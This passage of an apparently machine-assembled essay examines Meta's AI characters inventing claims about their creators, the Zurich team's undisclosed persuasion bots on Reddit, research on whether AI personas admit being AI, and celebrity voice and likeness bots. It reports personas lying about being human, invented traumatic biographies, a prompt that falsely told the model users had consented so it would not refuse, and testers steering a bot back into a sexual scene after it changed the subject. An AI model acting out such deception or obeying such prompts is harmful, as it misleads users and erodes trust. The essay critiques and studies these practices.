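Meta said little, so reporters questioned the bots. Attiah asked Liv about the racial and gender make-up of its creators, and Liv replied that there were 12, of whom ten were white men, one was a white woman and one was an Asian man. A few questions later, the bot said that its existence "currently perpetuates harm", then named its lead creator as "Dr. Rachel Kim". Morrow, writing for CNN, got similar answers from Grandpa Brian, whose replies compared its grandfatherly love to the tactics of cult leaders. Ma (2025) summarised both chats in *Meta AI accounts turn on the company that created them*.

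These answers are not evidence of how Meta built the characters, because the model had no access to that information. It generates each reply from its training, the persona instructions and the conversation so far. Meta said at launch that most of the characters' knowledge stopped before 2023, so the training text could hardly have described a team making characters for release in September 2023. The instructions could have included a list of staff, but there is no obvious reason to include one.

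The remaining explanation is the conversation, in which each of the bot's replies agreed with Attiah's question and went slightly further. Before Attiah asked about the team, the bot had already agreed that its creators "lacked diverse references". After that, a list of white men was the most likely continuation, whoever really built Liv. Attiah then treated the list as fact and asked how the bot could improve without Black creators. The bot accepted this too and condemned its design as disrespectful. When Attiah asked why anyone should engage with something disrespectful, it produced the line about perpetuating harm.

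Brian's story also changed under questioning. The bot first gave Morrow a flattering account in which a "diverse bunch" of creators had interviewed 100 retirees through Seniors Share Wisdom, a New York nonprofit that does not exist. Under further questioning, its "African American lead developers" were replaced by an Indian American one. When Morrow asked whether Meta had created Brian to drive profit, the bot answered yes, at length. It also dated its debut to 2020, three years before the launch, and added that it had been deceiving users for two years, which fits neither date.

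Attiah told Liv that it had given a white friend of hers an Italian American family history. Liv replied that Attiah had caught it in "a major inconsistency" and said it had told the friend this. A chatbot normally sees only the conversation it is in, so Liv probably had no record of what it was admitting to. It then said that Dr. Kim's team had given it tools for guessing a user's background from their choice of words, and that it treated white as a "neutral" identity.

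This explanation is the most serious of the "confessions", since it would mean that Meta had built a bot to profile users by race. Several people posted the shifting family histories, so those are real. The only evidence for the tools is the bot's own account, which also named a scientist whom nobody has identified. More likely, Liv's instructions did not specify its parents' ancestry, and the model made up a new one in each chat, influenced by what the user had written. That could still produce the pattern Attiah objected to, in which Liv presented itself differently to Black and white users, without anyone having designed it. Someone could have tested this by asking the same questions many times from different accounts, but Meta removed the bot before anybody did.

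Some of Liv's answers may not have been invented on the spot. Liv told Attiah that its creators had modelled it on Gloria Pritchett, a straight Colombian woman in the sitcom *Modern Family*, and the journalist Mady Castigan got the same answer in a separate chat. Such an odd detail, appearing twice, may have come from the persona instructions. Alternatively, the model might link "confident, sassy mother" with that character every time. Agreement between users makes an answer somewhat more credible, but only the instructions could confirm it.

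Attiah warned readers not to take the bot's statements as truth, but she still wrote that Liv had "said the quiet part out loud" about catering to white audiences, which only makes sense if the bot knew about it. The team's supposed make-up was also easy to believe because it resembled that of Meta's AI advisory group. As Attiah pointed out, that group consisted entirely of white men, but it was not the team that built Liv.

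The chats show that Meta released characters that invented facts about the company, a charity and their own history, and presented them in the voice of a trusted friend or grandfather. That is a serious fault in a profile that advertised itself as a "truth-teller", regardless of who took part in designing it. Meta could easily have reduced the problem by including a short, accurate statement of who wrote the character in the model's instructions and telling it to refer further questions to the company. The company would then have had to answer those questions, though Sweeney did not reply when Morrow asked whether Brian's story was credible.

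## 2025–2026: Experiments on AI accounts that pass as human

In January 2025, while critics were attacking Meta's labelled characters, researchers at the University of Zurich were running unlabelled AI accounts on Reddit. They had chosen r/changemyview, a forum of almost four million users where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who finds a reply convincing awards it a "delta". The deltas gave the researchers a public record of which comments had changed somebody's mind, which is rare on a social network.

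The experiment ran from November 2024 to March 2025. Ho (2025) reports in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* that the team tried to launch 34 accounts, but 21 were "shadow-banned" within two weeks, so they could still read the forum but nobody else could see their posts. The other 13 kept posting. The moderators counted about 1,700 comments and later released an archive of 1,532 comments from 33 accounts, which *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed.

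### How the bots wrote a comment

According to the team's draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), software picked out new posts that a model could answer without knowing about anything after 2023, and randomly assigned each to one of three methods. In the generic method, the models saw only the post. In the personalised method, another model first guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation from up to 100 of their latest posts and comments. The "community aligned" method used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that the team had trained further on delta-winning comments.

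With every method, the software produced 16 candidate replies, and a model picked one through a knockout tournament. The winning reply was posted after a random delay, typically around 15 minutes. The researchers said they read every comment before it was posted to make sure it was not harmful.

Many comments that passed this review contained invented personal histories. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes an account that wrote as a male survivor of statutory rape, giving his age and the woman's. Another account criticised the Black Lives Matter movement "as a Black man", and a third claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 42.9% of the archived comments claimed a first-person identity, such as a profession, a nationality or an experience of trauma. They used a language model to label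 the comments and found no systematic errors when they checked 100 of its identity labels by hand.

The instructions for guessing users' traits also contained a falsehood. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* prints the prompt, which told the model that the users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", though none had. The researchers probably included the line to keep the model from refusing the task.

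### What the draft reported

| Method | What the models had to work with | Comments that won a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | The post and guesses about the poster | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| Generic | The post only | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| Community aligned | The post and training on earlier winning comments | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Human users | Whatever they knew | 2.7% | 2–3% |

The bots won deltas three to six times as often as people did. Guessing strangers' ethnicity and politics to personalise replies was among the most intrusive parts of the experiment, but it produced almost no measurable benefit. If the three groups were about the same size, the personalised and generic methods differed by roughly two deltas, which could easily be chance.

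The human figure of 2.7% is easy to beat because it covers every direct reply to a post, including hurried ones, while each bot comment was chosen from 16 candidates. The draft also makes a fairer comparison, with individual users who had written at least 30 comments in the previous year. The generic bots did better than about 98% of these users, and the personalised bots did better than about 99%. The bots were therefore probably good at winning deltas, even if "six times better than humans" exaggerates how good.

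Other weaknesses are harder to fix. The bots commented on 1,061 posts, but the team excluded more than half because the posts were later deleted, leaving 478. If people who disliked the replies were more likely to delete their posts, the remaining cases would make the bots look more persuasive than they were. It is unclear from the draft whether the human figure also excludes deleted posts. A delta is also a public courtesy in a forum whose members say they are open to persuasion, and the team did not ask posters a week later what they believed.

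The largest gap is that the researchers never labelled any of the bots as AI, so they could not learn whether a label would have made the bots less persuasive. They also did not compare comments that had a false biography with comments that did not, so readers of the draft cannot tell whether the bots persuaded people with better arguments or by lying about who they were.

### The dispute over the experiment

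The forum bans undisclosed AI comments. The researchers told its moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended. More than a month of exchanges followed, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. The moderators told users about the experiment on 26 April.

The moderators also complained to the university and asked it to block the paper's publication, arguing that publishing it would encourage other researchers to run similar experiments. One moderator told Retraction Watch that the forum gladly helps researchers who ask first (*Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025). The moderators also pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum, without experimenting on anyone.

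Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands against the university and the team. Reddit banned all the accounts, and Lee promised that the company would get better at detecting fake ones.

The University of Zurich first defended the work, telling the moderators that the risks, including trauma, were minimal, that the insights were important, and that suppressing the paper would be disproportionate. The university also gave the lead researcher a formal warning. A few days after the moderators' announcement, it told reporters that its ethics committee had considered the study "exceptionally challenging" from the start. The committee had given the team non-binding advice to justify its approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and comply fully with the platform's rules. The draft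 paper mentions only that the committee approved the study. The university promised stricter reviews in future, including coordination with online communities before an experiment.

The researchers, who have stayed anonymous, apologised for breaking the forum's rules but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. They wrote that people behave differently when they know a bot may be trying to persuade them, so an experiment with consent could not show what malicious operators can already do. They added that their 10 to 15 posts a day were negligible next to the forum's 7,000. After further criticism they apologised again, gave up on publishing, and permanently stopped using the data, as Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports.

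The researchers' argument about consent is partly right. A warning before each comment would have changed the result, and nobody can award a delta in the downloaded copy that OpenAI used. Angeliki Kerasidou, a bioethicist at Oxford, told Ho that deception in research can be justified when its social value is high. But the need for secrecy does not explain why the bots posed as rape survivors. The team could have told the models not to claim personal experience, and would then have measured how well an undisclosed AI argues. That would have been less cruel and better science, because it would have separated the effect of the arguments from the effect of the impersonation.

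Sara Gilbert, who directs a research lab on online communities at Cornell University, asked whether people would still trust that they were not talking to bots and, if not, whether the forum could still serve its purpose. A few hundred fake comments are enough to raise that doubt about all the real ones, so counting posts also fails to measure the harm that worried her. Logan MacGregor, one of the moderators, told Ho that he felt violated, although he thought the researchers meant well and were right about the dangers of AI.

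### Whether people can tell

According to the draft, no user raised a concern that AI had written the comments, though some may have suspected a bot and said nothing. Reddit did much better than its users at spotting the accounts. Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* reports that the company removed 21 of the 34. A network can see how and when an account was set up and how it behaves across the site, while a reader usually has only the text and a username.

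Laboratory tests confirm that text alone is not enough to tell an AI from a human. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a version of the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a human by chatting. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), which reuses their transcripts, reports that each of the 284 participants played eight five-minute rounds, either as a judge or as a human witness. The judge chatted with a human and an AI on a split screen, then decided which was the human. A judge who guessed at random would pick the AI as the human half the time.

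*Who are you?* (2026) reports that judges picked GPT-4.5 over a real person as the human in 73% of games when it had a persona. The persona was an introverted, nerdy college student who liked internet culture. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) notes that the same model failed the test without the persona. GPT-4.5 could evidently already write like a human, but a plain assistant doesn't need to. It passed because of a short character description, which anybody who sets up an AI-operated account can write.

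Other tests had similar results. In an earlier public game with more than 1.5 million players, people chatted for two minutes with either a human or a bot, and recognised the bots only 60% of the time. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) predicted that Finnish would be harder for a model to fake and that judges would do better than chance. In its 36 games, judges gave the right final answer 47% of the time. The sample is small, and the true figure could be anywhere from about a third to a little over 60%, but the result gives no sign that speakers of a smaller language are safer.

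Machines were still easier to detect in speech. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges classified spoken dialogues correctly about 73% of the time. The nine AI models tested as judges averaged only 45%, so people would have done better judging a voice themselves than asking a general-purpose chatbot whether it was real.

People also mistake humans for AI. In an earlier two-player version of Jones and Bergen's test, judges identified humans as human only 66% of the time. If social network users had to find the bots themselves, they would accuse many real people.

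None of these tests took place in a live feed. The judges knew they might be talking to a machine and could ask it anything, while somebody scrolling past a comment usually has no such warning and asks no questions. *Identity from the Outside* notes that judges who could not question the other party did worse than chance, so people probably do worse in a feed than these figures suggest. But a follower who chats with an account for months has far longer than the tests' five minutes, and experienced judges and those familiar with language models did better in the tests. That advantage may not last, because the models keep improving.

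### Whether the account will admit it

A user who cannot tell whether an account is run by an AI could ask it. In the tests by Gausen and colleagues, most models given even a simple persona admitted to being an AI less than half the time. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (Diep, 2025) examined a less direct situation, in which the user asks how the account knows what it claims to know.

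Diep tested sixteen models whose weights are public, from small ones to some of the largest. Each model played a neurosurgeon, a financial advisor, a small business owner and a classical musician. For comparison, it also ran as an "AI assistant" and with no instructions. In every conversation, Diep asked the same four questions in the same order: how the model had acquired its knowledge, how it reasoned, what its limits were, and how it could justify relying on its own thinking. Diep ran 50 conversations with each model in each of the six conditions, which produced 19,200 answers. Another model then checked whether each answer acknowledged, directly or indirectly, that an AI was speaking.

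Without a professional persona, the models acknowledged being AI in 99.8% to 99.9% of answers, although no question asked about it. With one, the average fell to 36.2%. The financial advisor persona disclosed most often, at 60.1%, and the neurosurgeon persona least, at 24.0%. On the opening question alone, the neurosurgeon persona disclosed in only 3.8% of answers. One model described medical school, a six-year residency and thousands of operations over 25 years.

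Diep tested only one wording for each profession, so models' lower disclosure in medicine than in finance may not be due to the profession itself. The neurosurgeon's instructions mentioned fame, top hospitals and 25 years of experience, while the financial advisor's mentioned only hundreds of clients. The more detailed false biography may have made models less likely to disclose that they were AI. Disclosure also varied widely by model, with averages across the four professions ranging from 2.8% to 74.2%, and larger models did not reliably disclose more.

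These answers are a milder failure than a flat denial, because nobody had asked the models whether they were human. But they may do more damage, because someone who asks a "surgeon" about its training is deciding how far to trust its advice, while someone who asks whether it is human is already suspicious. The Zurich bots also invented experience to give people a reason to believe them.

Diep then tried to get the neurosurgeon persona to disclose more often that it was an AI by adding a single sentence to its instructions. "Always prioritize honesty" raised disclosure only from 22.7% to 26.2%. "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" raised it to 66.6%, and the model kept its role. Telling the model that it was "roleplaying as" a surgeon lowered disclosure to 12.4%. The effect of the "true nature" sentence varied by model, with disclosure rising 89.5 percentage points in one and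 falling 8 points in another.

Operators can therefore make a persona much more honest about being an AI by adding one specific sentence to its instructions, though they should test it on the model they plan to use. Those who want to deceive will leave the sentence out or override it with another instruction. When Gausen and colleagues combined a similar sentence with an order never to admit to being an AI, the models mostly followed the order.

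### Building the answer into the model

This is why Gausen and colleagues propose "disclosure by design", in which the developer trains the model to answer honestly when asked whether it is an AI, or attaches a filter that its customers cannot remove. Any business that builds a product on a model can leave out a label, and a phone call cannot display one. Some laws now also require an honest answer.

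In the tests, a model counted as disclosing only if it clearly identified itself as artificial. The researchers counted evasions as failures, including one reply that called the question of whether it was human "kinda deep for me". Other failures were lies, such as "I'm just Sarah—your totally normal, completely human friend!" Telling a model to stay in character lowered disclosure more than a persona alone did, and so did describing the character at greater length. Commercial personas tend to have both, so models may disclose less often in products than they did in the tests, which used short prompts.

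The team also asked the questions aloud, in six synthetic voices, to the two systems that could handle speech. GPT-4o disclosed more often in speech than in writing. EVI, Hume's voice model, showed no consistent pattern, and it disclosed unusually rarely in writing, even when acting as a plain assistant. A developer who tests only the text version of a model therefore learns little about the voice version.

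Gausen and colleagues suggest several ways to train models to disclose that they are AI. Developers could reward honest answers to questions about identity, add a disclosure rule to the principles a model uses to criticise its own drafts, or train the model on prompts that try to make it lie. The aim is to let operators change a model's tone and character but not its honesty about being an AI. Developers already use these methods to stop harmful answers, so the proposal needs no new techniques. But all of these methods can fail against a determined user, and there is little reason to expect them to work better for disclosure.

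### The objection from role-play

Gausen and colleagues argue that a model playing a character should disclose that it is an AI only when the user asks. Many people talk to AI characters because they enjoy the illusion, and repeated disclosures would spoil it. Under this rule, users can enjoy an uninterrupted story and still find out at once if they begin to wonder.

The rule is awkward when a user is playing out a story about androids and has their character ask, "Are you even human?" The user wants a line of dialogue, but the rule requires the AI to disclose what it is. The paper considers a fixed phrase such as "AI alert", which would avoid this confusion, but rejects it because people would have to know the phrase in whatever language they speak, and dishonest operators would know exactly which words to train against. That seems right, because a player whose scene is interrupted can carry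 on, while someone who sincerely asks and is lied to may build a friendship on the lie.

More seriously, as the researchers acknowledge, disclosure on request does nothing for people who never think to ask. It would help the followers of a persona like Jess, the imaginary nurse who insists she is human, but it would have done almost nothing on r/changemyview. The archive has 1,532 comments in 1,515 threads, so the bots almost never wrote twice in the same discussion, and a user who asked one whether it was human would probably have got no reply.

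Gausen and colleagues also overstate their case when they call disclosure the only mechanism that businesses using a model cannot remove. If a model's weights are public, an operator can retrain it to lie. The proposal is a good rule for commercial personas, because their operators mostly rent models from a few large companies, but it is a weak defence against covert accounts.

### Whether disclosure makes an AI less persuasive

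In the 2019 experiments on cooperation and telephone sales, bots were much less effective when they identified themselves as bots. Recent studies of argument have found a much smaller effect. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes a study in which Esther Boissin and colleagues asked 955 people about a conspiracy theory or another doubtful belief they held, then had GPT-4o argue against it with facts. The conversations weakened belief in conspiracy theories whether or not people recognised that they were talking to an AI.

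*LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) also found that labeling a bot as AI made little difference to its effectiveness. The bot suggested new arguments to groups, which produced an average of 16.6 distinct arguments when it appeared as an "AI moderator" and 17.4 when it appeared simply as a "moderator". This measures how widely people discuss a subject, not whether they change their minds, but it suggests that a bot can still be useful when it is labeled as AI.

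The difference from 2019 makes sense. A player deciding whether to cooperate has to guess what the partner will do, and a borrower has to trust the caller, but a fact about a conspiracy theory is equally true whoever states it. Many of the Zurich comments, however, relied on claims about the speaker. "I work at a domestic violence shelter" persuades only readers who believe the commenter works there, so an AI label would have made it unpersuasive. Disclosure probably weakens an AI's persuasion most when the persuasion depends on a lie about the speaker. This is a strong argument for requiring disclosure, since honest arguments lose little.

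An account can also be open about being an AI but hide its purpose. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this with 3,160 registered voters from three US states, who used a custom-built assistant for everyday tasks and knew it was an AI. For eight weeks, one group's assistant had secret instructions to argue against each user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everybody, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The others had an ordinary assistant, and at the end some of them had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

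The secret campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations and the single open conversation by 0.36, about ten times as much. For support of a $1,500 monthly payment, these are shifts of roughly 1 percentage point from the campaign and 21 from the conversation.

The secret campaign did so badly partly because the subject rarely came up. The assistant mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw a mention, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app. But low exposure doesn't explain the whole result. The secret instructions raised the share of users who met at least one such argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an estimate of about 0.07 for the people the campaign reached, still far below 0.36. The secret remarks were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation against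 212 in the open campaign, so they made a weaker argument than a sustained discussion would.

Users in the secret group were slightly more likely to say that the assistant seemed biased or was trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it or recommend it. People found the open chatbot far more biased and far more intent on persuading them, but it still changed their minds. Knowing that an AI wants to persuade you evidently offers little protection against a good argument, although Velez and colleagues cite other work in which chatbots were less persuasive when people perceived them as politically biased.

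These results are reassuring about assistants, but less so about covert accounts on a social network. An assistant has to wait until its user brings up a suitable topic, whereas a covert account can look for people already discussing it. The Zurich bots answered users who had just published an opinion and invited counterarguments. Velez and colleagues also gave their assistant deliberately restrained instructions, did not train it to be more persuasive, and chose only one topic. They note that even an effect as small as theirs could matter in a close election.

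### Groups of AI accounts

The persuasion experiments on Reddit, conspiracy beliefs and basic income measured how one AI affects one person at a time. Some researchers worry more about many accounts acting together. According to the Zurich draft, its results hint at how well AI-powered "botnets", networks of accounts under one operator, could blend into online communities. Jaidka and Ahmed warn that such systems could create an "artificial consensus".

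People judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it, particularly when those others appear to have reached it independently. A nurse, a veteran and a single father who all oppose the same policy look like three pieces of evidence. If one operator invented all three, they provide none, but a reader cannot tell this from any single comment. Inventing such people used to take paid writers, but a language model can produce hundreds of them, each with a different history and style, for very little money.

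People often cite the Zurich experiment as a warning, but it does not test whether a crowd of AI accounts can sway people by posing as a majority, because its accounts almost never appeared in the same thread. The evidence from real campaigns is mixed so far. Jaidka and Ahmed mention reports of operators who used OpenAI's models to write comments and invent personas, including some who failed to attract an audience. The danger is plausible, but none of these studies measured how much a crowd of convincing AI accounts changes what people believe.

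Coordination also makes an operator easier to catch. To look like a majority, a group needs many accounts active on the same posts, and each account can expose the others. Reddit stopped most of the Zurich accounts within two weeks, although they were hardly coordinating. A patient operator might do better than a university team, but would have to keep every account active for much longer.

The Zurich team called on platforms to build better detection and content verification. Jaidka and Ahmed argue that disclosure rules are not enough, and want independent auditors to examine how AI systems build credibility. They found that the Zurich bots cited outside sources in 74.8% of comments and disagreed with the poster in 93.3%, well above the rates earlier studies had found among the forum's human users. Auditors could look for such patterns in Meta's characters or a company's customer-service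 agent, because they would know whom to ask for access. Operators of covert networks will not volunteer for an audit, so platforms have to find these networks. Once a platform has found one, a disclosure rule makes it easier to act. Reddit did not have to prove that flippitjiBBer, the account that posed as a rape survivor, had lied about its past, because the forum already banned undisclosed bots.

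## 2025–2026: Licensed celebrity voices and copied likenesses

Disclosure does not protect the person whose face or voice an AI-operated account uses, so the law relies mainly on that person's consent. But an actor who agrees to license a voice can still hear it used in the kind of scene the company promised to avoid.

In September 2024, Meta began offering celebrity voices for its assistant, Meta AI, including those of Judi Dench, John Cena, Kristen Bell, Awkwafina and Keegan-Michael Key. Meta's payments for such voices sometimes reached seven figures, according to TechSpot's summary of an April 2025 Wall Street Journal investigation. The Journal's sources said Meta had assured the actors that it would not use their voices in sexually explicit conversations. Nusca (2025) wrote in *Meta changes AI chatbots after report* that the contracts themselves restricted such use.

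Like the celebrities behind Meta's 2023 characters, these actors could not approve the lines in advance. An actor typically records some samples, a speech model learns to read any text in that voice, and a language model writes the text during the conversation. The licence covers only the sound of the voice, so the actor has to trust the company about what the assistant will say. A contract can commit the company to limits on what the assistant says, but engineers still have to implement them through training, instructions or a filter.

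A company could therefore break its promise unintentionally, but people familiar with Meta's decisions told the Journal that the company had loosened its safeguards deliberately. Under pressure from Zuckerberg, it exempted romantic role-play from its ban on explicit content. That exemption conflicted with the promise to the actors unless Meta also kept their voices out of such scenes. The unpredictability of language models is a weaker excuse for Meta because it had just chosen to let its models do more.

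### The Wall Street Journal's tests

The Journal tested the bots over several months. In one conversation, a bot with Cena's voice took part in a graphic sexual scenario with a tester posing as a 14-year-old girl. In another, the tester asked what would happen if a police officer walked in after a sexual encounter with a 17-year-old fan. The bot described a scene in which officers arrest Cena for statutory rape and his wrestling career ends.

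In a letter to Meta, the South Carolina Attorney General (2025) and officials of 27 other states treated this answer as proof that the AI knew it was doing wrong. It is poor evidence of that, because a model that has learned from many stories can write a plausible arrest scene without such knowledge. The answer matters more for Cena, because the assistant used his licensed voice to play him, by name, as a sex offender. The officials asked Meta about minors' access and about bots that posed as minors, but not about the actors' consent.

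The bots also used the celebrity voices to discuss romantic encounters as characters the actors had played, such as Bell's Princess Anna from Disney's *Frozen*. Disney said it had never authorised this and demanded that Meta stop. A user can make the assistant speak as Anna in Bell's voice just by asking, but Disney owns the character, so a contract with Bell alone does not give Meta permission for this use.

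Meta called the Journal's testing "manipulative and unrepresentative of how most users engage with AI companions". This is a fair objection about frequency, since reporters who spend months looking for such scenes will find more of them than ordinary users do. But Meta had reportedly promised the actors that these scenes would not happen, and even one breaks that promise.

After seeing the findings, Meta blocked sexual role-play in Meta AI for accounts registered to minors and sharply restricted explicit audio in the celebrity voices. In the Journal's later tests, Meta AI still often went along with romantic fantasies when users said they were under age. It sometimes changed the subject, for example to building a snowman, but testers could get round this by telling it to return to the earlier scene. The restrictions on teenagers became a much larger dispute later in 2025. The restriction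 on explicit audio mattered most to the actors, and Meta could have made it before launch.

### What a better licence would contain

A voice licence for a chatbot would work better if it treated the voice as a continuing service, which changes whenever the company changes the model. It could list the permitted uses, such as weather, recipes and directions, instead of naming a few forbidden ones. The actor's representatives could test the assistant before launch and after each major update. The actor needs a way to have the voice switched off quickly, because damages awarded two years later do not remove the recordings users have shared. When the licence ends, the company should have to delete the speech model so that the company can no longer use it to produce the voice.

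Since January 2025, California and New York have refused to enforce certain contract terms that let a company use a digital replica, a computer-made copy of someone's voice or likeness, in place of work the person would otherwise have done. Such a term is unenforceable if it does not describe the intended uses reasonably specifically and the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union in the negotiations. These laws help an unknown actor who signs away a voice in a standard form, but they would do little for Dench or Cena, who could afford good lawyers. It is also uncertain whether millions of private chats count as work that an actor would otherwise have done in person.

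### The celebrity bots that nobody licensed

Four months after the Journal's report, Reuters found dozens of chatbots on Meta's platforms that used celebrities' names and likenesses without permission. The article, published by KSL as *Meta created flirty chatbots of Taylor Swift, other celebrities without permission*, also names Scarlett Johansson, Anne Hathaway and Selena Gomez. Unlike Meta's 2023 characters, which gave Kendall Jenner's face another name, these bots used the stars' own names, and in several weeks of testing they often insisted that they were the real people.

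The bots routinely made sexual advances and invited the tester to meet. When he said he was single, a Taylor Swift bot suggested that they write a love story about him and "a certain blonde singer". Swift bots also invited him to the singer's home in Nashville and to her tour bus. When asked for intimate pictures, bots of adult stars produced realistic images of the stars in lingerie or in the bath. Other public bots imitated child celebrities, including a 16-year-old film actor. When a tester asked that bot for a picture at the beach, it generated a realistic shirtless image of the actor.

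Users had made many of the bots with Meta's own tool, but a product leader in Meta's generative AI division had made at least three, two of them "parody" versions of Swift. She had also made one of the racing driver Lewis Hamilton. Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, said that her bots were part of product testing, but their counters showed more than 10 million interactions in total. That total covers everything she had made, including a dominatrix and a "Roman Empire Simulator", although it is often attributed to the celebrity bots alone. The Swift bots' share is unknown.

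Stone said that Meta's tools should not have produced intimate images of the adults or any pictures of child celebrities, and blamed the lingerie pictures on poor enforcement of the company's rules. He defended the bots themselves, saying that Meta's rules prohibited "direct impersonation" but allowed celebrity characters labeled as parody. Reuters found that some bots had no such label. Meta deleted about a dozen bots, both labeled and unlabeled, shortly before the article appeared, and Stone would not comment on why.

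The parody defence is weak even for the bots labelled as parody. A parody comments on its target or mocks it, and the audience must understand that it isn't the real thing. The Swift bots didn't joke about Swift. They used her appeal to flirt with strangers, and a bot that claims to be the real singer contradicts the label on its profile. If the label were enough, anyone could avoid a ban on impersonation by adding it.

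Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, who leads the performers' union SAG-AFTRA, warned that the bots could also endanger stars, who already have stalkers. A bot that looks and talks like a star, and claims to be one, may encourage an obsessive fan to form an attachment. An invitation to a real singer's home makes that worry fairly concrete. Hathaway's spokesman said she knew about the intimate images and was considering her response. Representatives of Swift, Johansson and Gomez did not answer or declined to comment.

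### The laws and where they stand

The United States has no general federal right of publicity, so protection varies by state. A Senate bill would change this, and Denmark has proposed a broader right for everyone.

| Law | What needs consent | Protection after death | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's right of publicity | Using a person's name, voice, photograph or likeness on products or in advertising | 70 years | In force; rules on digital replicas of the dead since January 2025 |
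| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | Commercial use of a likeness, and publishing a person's voice, whether real or simulated | 10 years, and longer if the heirs keep using the rights | In force since July 2024 |
| New York's Civil Rights Law | Using a living person's likeness or voice in advertising or trade; some replicas of dead performers | 40 years | In force; tighter consent rules for the dead since December 2025 |
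| NO FAKES Act, a US Senate bill | Digital replicas of anyone's voice or visual likeness | Up to 70 years in the 2025 version | A Senate committee approved it in June 2026; it was awaiting a full Senate vote in July |
| Denmark's likeness bill | Sharing realistic digital imitations of anyone's appearance or voice | 50 years in the earlier draft | The culture minister introduced it in October 2026 |

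### Who may consent, and for how long

Consent must normally come from the person shown. A parent or guardian decides for a child under California's statute, and heirs or other rights holders decide after a death. Tennessee also lets a record company sue on behalf of an artist it has under exclusive contract. None of these laws lets a fan or a Meta employee consent for Taylor Swift.

The NO FAKES Act would extend protection beyond performers. McDermott (2026), in *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*, describes it as creating a federal intellectual property right in a person's voice and likeness, and Ripon Advance's *Senate Judiciary Committee passes Blackburn’s bipartisan NO FAKES Act* (2026) reports that it would cover all Americans. This broad coverage matters because most people's likenesses have no market value, so a law based on lost licence fees does little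 for someone like a teacher whose pupils make a bot of her.

Contracts mostly determine how long consent lasts. Meta's 2023 deals to use celebrities' faces were for two years. The 2025 version of the NO FAKES Act would have capped a licence for a living adult's digital replica at ten years, and a minor's at five years or the minor's 18th birthday, whichever came first. A cap is especially sensible for young creators, because nobody at 19 can foresee what a company will be able to do with their voice at 40. But ten years is a long time in AI. A licence signed in 2016 would have covered both the canned replies of that period and today's companion chatbots.

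### Which uses need consent

California's statute covers uses on products and in advertising, and state courts also recognise a somewhat wider right. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, told Reuters that the state's law prohibits taking someone's likeness for commercial advantage, with exceptions for work that is entirely new. He doubted that the bots qualified, because they only used the stars' images. California's courts ask whether the likeness is raw material for something new or the main thing on offer. A Swift bot mainly offers her likeness, since few people would have chatted with the same flirting persona under an unknown name.

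Voices raise a further problem because a synthetic voice need not contain any recording of the person. In 1988, a US appeals court ruled on a Ford advertisement in which a singer imitated Bette Midler. The court held that California's statute covered only a person's actual voice, although Midler could still rely on the broader right established by case law. Tennessee's ELVIS Act closes this gap by covering simulations of a voice that listeners can readily identify. This rule is better for AI because an imitation affects Cena in the same way whether the model copied his recordings or a good impressionist's.

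B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026) reports that Denmark's bill would forbid sharing realistic digital imitations of people's looks and voices without their consent. Somebody had turned a photograph from the profile of the culture minister, Zenia Stampe, into a video in which she appeared to speak. A hobbyist's celebrity bot would risk breaking the rule even if it earned nothing. The bill fits a bot's public profile better than its private replies, because a picture that a bot makes for one user in a closed chat may not count as shared until that user passes it on.

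Both proposals have to leave room for satire. Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) reports that the Danish bill would allow parody and political or social criticism unless it amounts to misinformation that seriously endangers others. Stampe told B.T. that the line would be hard to draw and that courts should decide when satire is only an excuse. Leaving that decision to courts is more credible than Meta's system, in which the company accepted a bot maker's own claim that the bot was a parody. Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel* reports that a few US senators raised free-speech concerns about the NO FAKES Act but thought they could settle them before a full vote.

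### Whether the user or the platform is liable

The user who writes a celebrity persona is an obvious defendant but often not worth suing, because a fan may have no commercial aim and no money. Meta supplied the model, generated the pictures and had a commercial interest in the attention the personas drew, but it could argue that it only hosted what its users had made.

US law partly supports that answer. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects websites from liability for content that others provide. It makes an exception for intellectual property law, but courts disagree on whether this includes a state's right of publicity. The federal appeals court for California has ruled that it does not, while the one for Pennsylvania let a television presenter sue Facebook over her photograph. A federal right like the one in the NO FAKES Act would fall much more clearly within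 the exception.

Section 230 also fits chatbots badly. The user provides a name and a few lines of description, but Meta's model writes the flirtatious messages and generates the lingerie images, so it is hard to describe them as somebody else's content. Meta's position is weakest for the bots its product leader made, including the Swift bots, because a Meta employee wrote the personas and Meta's model wrote the replies.

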